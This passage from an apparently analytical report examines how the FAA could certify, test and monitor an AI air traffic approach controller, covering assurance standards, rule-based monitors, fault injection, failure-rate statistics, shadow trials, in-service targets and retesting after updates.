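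European rules may not allow this. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first reject learned components at levels A and B, and will not lower a component's level just because it is part of a larger system. If EASA applies that to a planner behind a monitor, the planner would stay at AL1 and could not be approved. All three authors work for aerospace companies, which would benefit from easier approval, but the limits they describe largely match those in the draft standard.

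### European and departmental rules

In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. In a notice carried in Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, EASA promised a second proposal in 2026 that would write the framework into the rules for each part of aviation. EASA plans to amend the rules for air traffic services, controller licences and ground equipment, among others. But its September 2026 summary of its work did not mention the second proposal.

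That summary, a conference paper by EASA (2026), divides AI into four levels. Level 0 covers automated analysis that plays no part in decisions, and Level 3 covers systems that work with little or no human intervention. ADVISE would be Level 1, in which AI assists a person. APPROVE and ACT look like Level 2, in which the AI acts under human oversight. EASA warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, and expects training, alerts and a workable way to override the system.

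In June, EASA (2026) went further than the joint standard by releasing draft guidance that covers reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems. It took comments until 12 August. The guidance does not bind the FAA, but a company hoping to sell the same system in Europe would have good reason to follow it.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's AI policy of 26 August (2026) covers the department's own use of AI, including the FAA's, but not products that airlines or manufacturers use. Under the policy, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for actions that significantly affect safety or critical infrastructure. ACT clearly meets that definition. ADVISE should count as high-impact too. An official might argue that it doesn't because the controller makes the decision, but people follow wrong advice too often for that argument to be convincing.

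The policy requires human oversight and monitoring but sets no method for testing a model and no acceptable error rate. The department's AI chief reviews high-impact AI uses elsewhere in the department but delegates approval of the FAA's uses, so the FAA would probably approve its own AI controller.

Under one clause, the department destroys the prompts and outputs of generative AI after seven days unless staff have moved them into an official record system. This could undermine the safety requirements for H1 and H4, because the language model's clearances are generative AI output and reviewers would need them to find errors that the monitor missed. The FAA should therefore classify the H1 log as an official record before the system starts work. Otherwise, by the time the four-week count of blocked clearances reached its limit, the department would have destroyed most of the model's output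 from that period.

### Assuring the model itself

When the old standards don't fit a component, developers can produce new evidence for it, surround it with conventional software, or keep it away from safety-critical work.

Some tasks need new assurance evidence. Nobody has written fixed rules that recognise speech as well as trained models do, so a readback checker will almost certainly use a trained model. Better assurance could also prevent errors that a monitor cannot detect, such as a safe turn instruction sent to the wrong flight.

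The most developed idea, which EASA includes in "learning assurance", is to trace requirements to data instead of code. For the reference system, a requirement to handle eastward landings in cloud and heavy traffic would be traced to a set number of recordings of such landings for training and a separate set for testing. An auditor could then have found the shortage of eastward landings before the AI entered service. But good data don't guarantee that the model learned the right thing. EASA also wants developers to establish an upper bound on how much worse a model might perform on new data than in tests, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that researchers are still looking for practical ways to do this.

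*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), an FAA research report published in July, attempts this at the highest level. Its example is an AI that lines an aircraft up with the runway. It builds an argument around three "overarching properties":

- **Intent:** the specification describes what people actually want.
- **Correctness:** the system does what the specification says.
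- **Innocuity:** anything else the system does causes no unacceptable harm.

The FAA's roadmap calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI. Any of the planner's millions of weights might contribute to unintended behaviour. The July report says its method needs more work, so a panel could not yet rely on the method for an AI controller.

ACAS X, a newer standard for collision avoidance equipment, is a partial precedent. According to the roadmap, machine learning helped to produce its risk models. But ACAS X's job is much narrower than an approach controller's.

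### Surrounding it with ordinary software

The monitor follows this approach. Engineers can write it from rules, trace every line and test it to AL1, as the example with "and" and "or" showed. Because the monitor stays the same when developers retrain the planner, much of the safety case does too.

The FAA's roadmap raises the awkward question of why a backup that can guarantee safe performance shouldn't be used all the time. In the reference system, the rule-based fallback can only keep aircraft safe until a controller takes over, and cannot bring in 36 arrivals an hour. The monitor can only veto clearances and cannot suggest better ones.

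A more serious weakness is that compliance with DO-278A shows that software meets its requirements, but not that those requirements cover every danger. Even an AL1 monitor that meets all its requirements could give the wrong result because of a false altitude or a climb agreed by telephone, as described earlier. The panel therefore needs the hazard analysis to identify the right rules before programmers implement them.

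### Keeping it out of safety-critical functions

The most cautious option is to use AI only where its mistakes cannot quickly endanger an aircraft. Ryan reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has promised AI will assist controllers and not replace them, which suggests a similar approach. This approach also helps with H2, because if the AI fails while a controller is already giving all the clearances, nobody has to take over the radio.

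But AI that only gives advice can still be dangerous. A poor cruising altitude suggested by the Collins tool may make a flight burn more fuel, and a controller still has to approve any change of altitude. ADVISE is riskier because it could propose a descent into another aircraft's path, and the controller may read that out within seconds. A panel should therefore not give ADVISE a low assurance level just because a person speaks the clearance. To keep AI out of safety-critical work, the FAA would have to limit it to planning hours ahead, as SMART does.

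A ban would also give up some possible benefits. EASA says that some uses of AI can improve safety in ways that conventional methods cannot. One example would be an AI that notices a developing conflict before a tired controller does, but a ban would prevent the FAA from finding out whether it works.

### Which requirements each approach supports

The reference system needs all three approaches, because its safety requirements depend on different kinds of components.

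| Hazard | Assure the model | Surround it | Keep it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | Speech recognition for the readback comparison | Monitor, fixed phrases, expiring clearances, rules for TCAS manoeuvres, log | No ACT for light aircraft without TCAS, controller supervision |
| H2 | Planning that leaves 60 seconds of safe flight | Heartbeats, nearby receiver, transmission timer, automatic stop on arrivals | Separate routes and a backup radio with no learned parts |
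| H3 | None of the listed requirements | Source comparison, radar-only monitor, movement and altitude checks, time stamps, authentication, quarantine | No ACT for a flight whose sources disagree |
| H4 | Envelope matched to training data, detector for unfamiliar situations, frozen and retested models | Five-second deadline, rule-based fallback, triggers, software checks on rollback | Emergency versions in ADVISE only |

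Conventional software supports the most requirements, and developers can already build it to an established standard. It could take over one more if the monitor checked that every clearance leaves 60 seconds of safe flight. The panel would then not have to trust the planner to ensure this.

The detector for unfamiliar situations is harder to fit to a standard. If it is also a trained model, it has the same assurance problem as the planner. Until a suitable standard exists, the panel could have the detector's alarms move the system to a more cautious mode but give them no credit in the risk score.

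These choices affect the price, so the FAA should settle them before it signs a contract. Its acquisition guidance says the comparison with DO-278A should ideally happen before the award, to help evaluate suppliers. Each bidder could list its learned components, the assurance level each one needs, and the conventional software that protects against their errors. The FAA could then easily identify any bidder that cannot say what would stop a wrong clearance from its planner.

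## How is each mitigation tested before and after the system goes live?

The residual risk predicted in the four worksheets assumes that every safety requirement works. The FAA warns in its acquisition guidance that nobody can determine the true residual risk unless the programme links its requirements to tests. Verification tests check that the developers built what they specified, and validation tests check that the product does the job people need. The monitor could pass every verification test of its separation rule and still fail validation, because it has no data on climbs that controllers agree by telephone.

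The FAA expects a preliminary test plan before it chooses an investment option and a final plan before the system enters service. A plan for the reference system could start with the table below, which traces one main requirement from each worksheet. The pass criteria are assumptions.

| Hazard | Safety requirement | Test before service | Pass criterion | Target in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
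| H1 | The monitor blocks clearances that would break separation | Engineers give it deliberately wrong clearances in recorded traffic | It blocks 3,000 in a row | It blocks no more than one clearance in 10,000 and misses no more than two wrong ones a year |
| H2 | Heartbeats reveal a dead link, and the controller takes over on the backup radio | Engineers cut links in a simulator while controllers supervise the AI | The alarm sounds within 10 seconds 300 times in a row, and controllers prevent 59 near misses in a row | The system detects every dead ground link within 10 seconds, and the backup works in every daily check |
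| H3 | Software compares radar and ADS-B positions | Engineers add slow drifts to recorded positions | It flags 300 drifts in a row within 15 seconds of the gap passing 0.5 nautical miles | It flags every such gap within 15 seconds, and reviewers find no more than one undetected wrong position a year |
| H4 | Triggers move the system from ACT to APPROVE | Engineers simulate storms, heavy computing load and repeated errors | The system leaves ACT at the set limit 300 times in a row | The monitor blocks fewer than 24 clearances in any four weeks, and 999 in 1,000 answers arrive within five seconds |

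A monitor that misses one wrong clearance in 1,000 has a 5% chance of blocking 3,000 in a row, so a run that long gives 95% confidence that its miss rate is below one in 1,000. Similarly, 300 successes in a row show a failure rate below one in 100, and 59 show a rate below one in 20, the rate assumed in the H2 worksheet for one lost frequency. The 59 trials need to be spread across many controllers, because one person who practised the same emergency 59 times would become unusually good at it.

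If the monitor misses one clearance during the test, engineers need about 4,700 attempts with no second miss to reach the same confidence. If they repair the monitor after the miss, they have to start counting again.

### Component tests, fault injection and fast simulation

Component tests examine one part at a time. Engineers can give the monitor two flight paths whose minimum separation they already know, or play recorded readbacks to the speech recogniser. These tests are cheap and easy to repeat, and the assurance standards already require many of them. But they don't show how the parts affect one another. For example, the monitor and the planner could each pass even though both depend on the same false altitude.

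In fault injection, engineers deliberately break something in the assembled system. They might stop the radar feed, freeze the time stamps or flood a network line with messages, then check that the alarm sounds and the backup works. Fault injection covers only faults that somebody has thought of. If two types of router were incompatible, as L3Harris says, cutting a cable would not have reproduced November's nationwide failure.

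The test of H1 with 3,000 deliberately wrong clearances has a similar limit. Engineers invent those errors, so they are unlikely to share a cause with the monitor's own mistakes. The test can support the assumption that the monitor misses one unrelated error in 1,000. It provides little evidence for the worksheet's assumption that 1% of AI errors have a cause that also makes the monitor fail, which can only be tested with errors the AI itself makes.

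Fast simulation runs the AI on artificial traffic faster than real time, so engineers can test far more situations than they could create by hand. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes a simulator that runs up to 200 times faster than real time. The reference system could run at only about ten times real-time speed, because its planner keeps its computer busy 10% of the time when running in real time.

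### How many hours show that a failure is rare?

If failures happen independently at a steady rate of *p* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*pT*). For 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, engineers need enough hours to make that chance 5%:

e^(−*pT*) = 0.05, so *T* = ln(20) ÷ *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

| Rate to show, per hour | Hours without a failure | One position | 1,000 simulated sectors | The same at ten times normal speed |
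|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ | 34 years | 12.5 days | 30 hours |
| 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,400 years | 3.4 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁹ | 340,000 years | 340 years | 34 years |

All these figures assume nonstop running with no failures. Engineers can run a simulation for four months but not for 34 years, so they also deliberately search for failures.

Engineers can estimate how often a rare failure happens by restarting simulations from the runs that come closest to it. Suppose one run in 100 brings two aircraft within 2 nautical miles of each other. Engineers save those moments and restart the simulation from them many times, with different winds and pilot delays. If one restart in 100 brings the aircraft within 1 nautical mile, and one restart in 100 from that point brings them within 500 feet, the overall rate of near misses within 500 feet is one in a million runs. With 10,000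 runs at each of the three stages, engineers would see about 100 of these near misses. In 30,000 ordinary runs, they would have only a 3% chance of seeing any.

This search is also good for finding design flaws, because each near miss comes with a recording of what led to it. But the calculated rate depends on how often the simulator makes crews respond slowly or winds change. If the simulator makes a dangerous delay ten times rarer than it really is, the estimate could be ten times too low. The search also cannot find a failure the simulator leaves out, such as one that begins with a telephone call.

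Small errors in simulated flight paths can matter too. Carvell and colleagues replayed clearances from 46 trainee exercises in their simulator and compared the resulting paths with those from NATS's training college. For the three exercises, average errors were 0.17 to 0.26 nautical miles horizontally and 10 to 37 feet vertically. Up to 8% of the aircraft in an exercise had errors larger than half the required separation, the limit instructors had suggested, and the researchers checked those aircraft by hand.

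That accuracy is reasonable for an exam, but 0.17 nautical miles is about 1,000 feet, twice the distance that divides a Minor encounter from a Major one. The simulator could therefore easily put an encounter in the wrong class. This check also compared one simulator with another, so it does not show how closely either matches real aircraft.

### Giving an AI the trainee's exam

Simulations with controllers can test whether people can work with the AI, as in the takeover trials for H2, or whether experts think it controls traffic well, as in the NATS test of Hawk and Falcon described under H1. That test was part of Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter.

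The researchers adapted a five-month course for new controllers to test an AI agent. Developers could practise on about 30 exercises but could not see the three used in the exam. Instructors graded each run on a four-point scale and wrote a report. A certified assessor then decided whether the agent had passed in each skill.

| Skill | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
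|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Controlling | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Planning | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Coordination | Pass | Fail | Pass |

Coordination here mostly meant delivering aircraft to the next sector at the agreed altitude. Falcon passed because its developers had made this a fixed condition of every plan. Hawk missed the altitude three times in January, once badly enough to affect two other sectors. Its developers changed its rules, and it did not miss the altitude in August. They needed the written comments to make this change, because a failing grade alone would not have shown them what to fix.

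The exam omitted speech, and the researchers fixed the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance, so the telephone problem could not arise. Neither agent is a learned component, so the results also don't show how a trained planner would perform.

Experts also disagree about what counts as good control. In a separate check, at least seven instructors graded each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. They were about as consistent when grading agents as when grading trainees. More than one reviewer should therefore judge each doubtful clearance from the reference system.

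Carvell and colleagues think Eurocontrol's prototype, ARGOS, has come closest to automating controllers' decisions in real operations. It relies on rules of thumb and is not yet in service.

### Shadow mode

Shadow mode uses real traffic instead of artificial traffic. According to *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), Project Bluebird aims to run the world's first live shadow trial of a sector.

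For the reference system, a year of nonstop running should produce about 158 wrong clearances, as calculated earlier. The actual count would usually fall between 133 and 183, so engineers could estimate the error rate to within about 16%. They could also see whether the monitor blocks the AI's own errors. If it blocks all of the first 300, the panel can be 95% confident that the monitor misses fewer than one in 100. Collecting 300 errors would take almost two years in one sector, or about ten weeks in ten sectors.

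The worksheet uses an assumed miss rate for the monitor of slightly more than one in 100, so three or four misses in 300 would be expected. Ten misses would mean that the planner and the monitor share a larger weakness than the panel assumed.

Shadow mode can't show whether the AI's plan would have worked when the controller chooses a different one, because the aircraft follow the controller's instructions. For example, the AI might plan to turn a flight early and descend it later, while the controller does the opposite. After the controller's first instruction, the AI has to make a new plan for a situation it would not have created. Engineers could copy the traffic into a simulator at each disagreement and let the AI continue for ten minutes, but the result would again depend on the simulator.

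### Limited live use and the FAA's independent assessment

The first live trial would use ADVISE in quiet hours. It would show whether pilots understand the clearances and whether controllers find the proposals useful or distracting, but it would reveal very little about rare errors. Suppose the trial runs for six hours a night over eight weeks, with ten arrivals an hour and five clearances per arrival. Of the 16,800 clearances, on average, one or two would be wrong. There is almost a one in five chance that the trial would produce no errors, and managers could easily mistake that result for proof of safety.

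Later trials could add busier hours, then APPROVE, then ACT for westward landings. Each step should have its own pass criteria, because a controller who catches errors in ADVISE may not catch them in ACT.

The FAA's safety office carries out an independent operational assessment of selected major systems before they enter full service, and an AI controller would be an obvious candidate. The organisation running the purchase first declares that the system is ready. A team from the safety office then works with the people who will operate and maintain the system to evaluate the whole of it in an operational setting, against questions set in advance. The results go to the official who decides whether the system can enter service. Any new hazard goes back through the safety process.

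This assessment can reveal problems the developers have become used to, such as a confusing mode display. But it is still too short to measure a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour.

The FAA's most visible AI trial of 2026 involved SMART, its planning tool. In May, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said he hoped for a "soft test" in September and full operation by the end of the year, according to CAPA's *FAA hoping to test SMART system in Sep-2026* (2026). In the October letter published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, lawmakers asked whether anyone had formally approved SMART for service and whether the FAA had skipped any review steps to meet the launch date. They also asked which measures would be used to judge whether the 90-day evaluation had succeeded.

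Whoever runs a trial of an AI controller should answer that last question before the trial starts. Otherwise, once the results are in, managers can pick whichever figures look best, such as minutes saved.

### Targets based on events that happen often

Once the system is in service, the panel's safety performance targets replace the pass criteria. The H1 assumptions show why these should track events milder than the worst effect:

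| Event | Expected a year at one position | Expected a year at 20 positions |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor blocks a wrong clearance | 156 | 3,100 |
| A wrong clearance gets past the monitor | 1.7 | 35 |
| The controller misses it too | 0.17 | 3.5 |
| Two aircraft pass within 500 feet | 0.00017 | 0.0035 |

One position would have a near miss about every 5,800 years, so a year without one would be almost certain even if the AI were 100 times worse than the panel thought. Blocked clearances would reveal a change much sooner.

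Reviewers would need software that checks recorded flights to find the one or two faulty clearances, out of almost 1.6 million, that get past the monitor. This software would have an advantage over the monitor because it could use the path each aircraft actually flew. The FAA already collects and analyses radar tracks automatically, and has another system that picks out risky encounters for review.

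The H1 target allows two missed clearances a year. Even if the assumptions are right, three or more would occur by chance in about one year in four. The cause of each miss is therefore more informative than the total. Three misses from a shared error in predicting turns would be much more worrying than three unrelated ones.

### The monitoring plan

The panel also writes a monitoring plan for each hazard that states what staff will measure, how often and for how long, and how they will check for effects on neighbouring systems. For H2, technicians could test the backup radio every day, and neighbouring facilities could record how often they have to hold arrivals.

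The FAA's monitoring period varies with the change. A new procedure may need only a short period while people get used to it, but a new separation standard may need several years. An AI controller is closer to a new separation standard, because some seasonal and wind conditions occur rarely.

If the risk is higher than predicted, staff must notify the official who accepted the risk. Whether that official calls the panel back or accepts the higher risk, the FAA requires a revised safety document and new signatures for both approval and risk acceptance. According to the FAA, the prediction may have been wrong because protections don't work well enough, the initial analysis contained a mistake, or there were unintended consequences or a new hazard.

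Suppose the monitor misses eight clearances in a year instead of two. If all eight involve eastward landings, the facility could forbid ACT in that direction while engineers repair the fault. Accepting the higher rate would be quicker, but it would leave a known weakness in service. The FAA's safety office also independently assesses systems after they enter service, which could show whether local managers have become too tolerant of known faults.

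### The warnings before the 2025 Washington collision

Monitoring is useful only if someone acts on the results. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National in January 2025, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US aviation accidents, reviewed earlier encounters there. It counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and a commercial aircraft came within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of them, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

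The airport had one very close encounter every two weeks over a period with about 944,000 commercial operations. The rate was 9 × 10⁻⁵ per operation, which falls in the FAA's Probable band. The records existed before the collision, but the FAA had not used them to separate the helicopter route from the approach path.

Part of the problem was that the FAA did not always count a close pass between aircraft as a warning. Controllers could let a helicopter crew keep clear of an airliner by sight, so the two aircraft could come very close without anyone breaking a separation rule. In its 2026 manual, the FAA acknowledges that it used to judge risk mainly by whether operations followed the rules or kept aircraft separated, and that some operations within the rules had introduced risk. It says it will rely more on data about the risk itself, and it warns against assuming that something will not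 happen because it has not happened before.

The FAA has since changed some of its practices. In May 2026, Bedford gave senators a summary of progress on 35 recommendations to the agency, according to a Senate Commerce Committee transcript (2026). AVweb's *Bedford Discusses ‘State of American Aviation’ in House Hearing* reported plans for a new Safety Integration Office to improve how the agency identifies hazards.

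Bedford also told the House that during a government shutdown the FAA had applied the lessons of the collision. Warnings of short staffing at key facilities rose from single digits to more than 80 on 8 November, and the agency temporarily cut flights at 40 major airports. This is the FAA's account of its own decision, but it shows the agency acting on a warning before an accident.

Each of the reference system's targets should have a limit, a deadline and a named person who must act. If reviewers find a third missed clearance in a year, for example, the sector could switch from ACT to APPROVE that day and stay there until engineers find the cause. Chance alone would trigger this about once every four years, but a few weeks in APPROVE would be worth it to catch a real fault.

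### Retesting after an update

An update can make some of the earlier evidence worthless. The tests to repeat depend on what changed.

| Change | Tests to repeat | Evidence that still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained planner | New hidden exercises, targeted search, response times, shadow mode | The monitor's results on the 3,000 deliberately wrong clearances |
| Rewritten monitor | Code tests, the 3,000 wrong clearances, shadow mode | The planner's error rate |
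| New speech software | Readbacks, similar call signs, accents, spoken numbers | Tests of the planner's choices |
| New arrival procedure | Planner, monitor and operating envelope under the new procedure | Tests of the radios and links |
| New computers | Response times, link failures, comparison with the old computers' outputs | The planner's error rate, if the outputs match |

A retrained planner can make different errors, so engineers have to restart their counts of the real errors the monitor blocks and the hours without a failure. The exam exercises also need replacing from time to time, because once developers have repaired a planner using an assessor's comments, the same exercises mainly test whether they fixed those particular mistakes.

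Averages can hide problems like the one in the H4 update, which doubled the errors on eastward landings from three to six per 5,000 clearances. The old model should make about nine errors in 15,000 eastward clearances. If the limit is 15 errors, the new model has a 79% chance of reaching it, compared with 4% for a model as good as the old one.

Only 5% of clearances are for eastward landings, so collecting 15,000 of them in shadow mode would take about ten weeks. Developers could instead replay 83 hours of recorded eastward landings in about eight hours, provided they had kept those recordings out of the training data.

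If retesting changes the predicted residual risk or leads to a new safety requirement, the FAA requires new signatures for approval and risk acceptance. It does not require them for extra data that leave the risk and the protections unchanged. The office should still keep those data, because the next update may fail in the same place.
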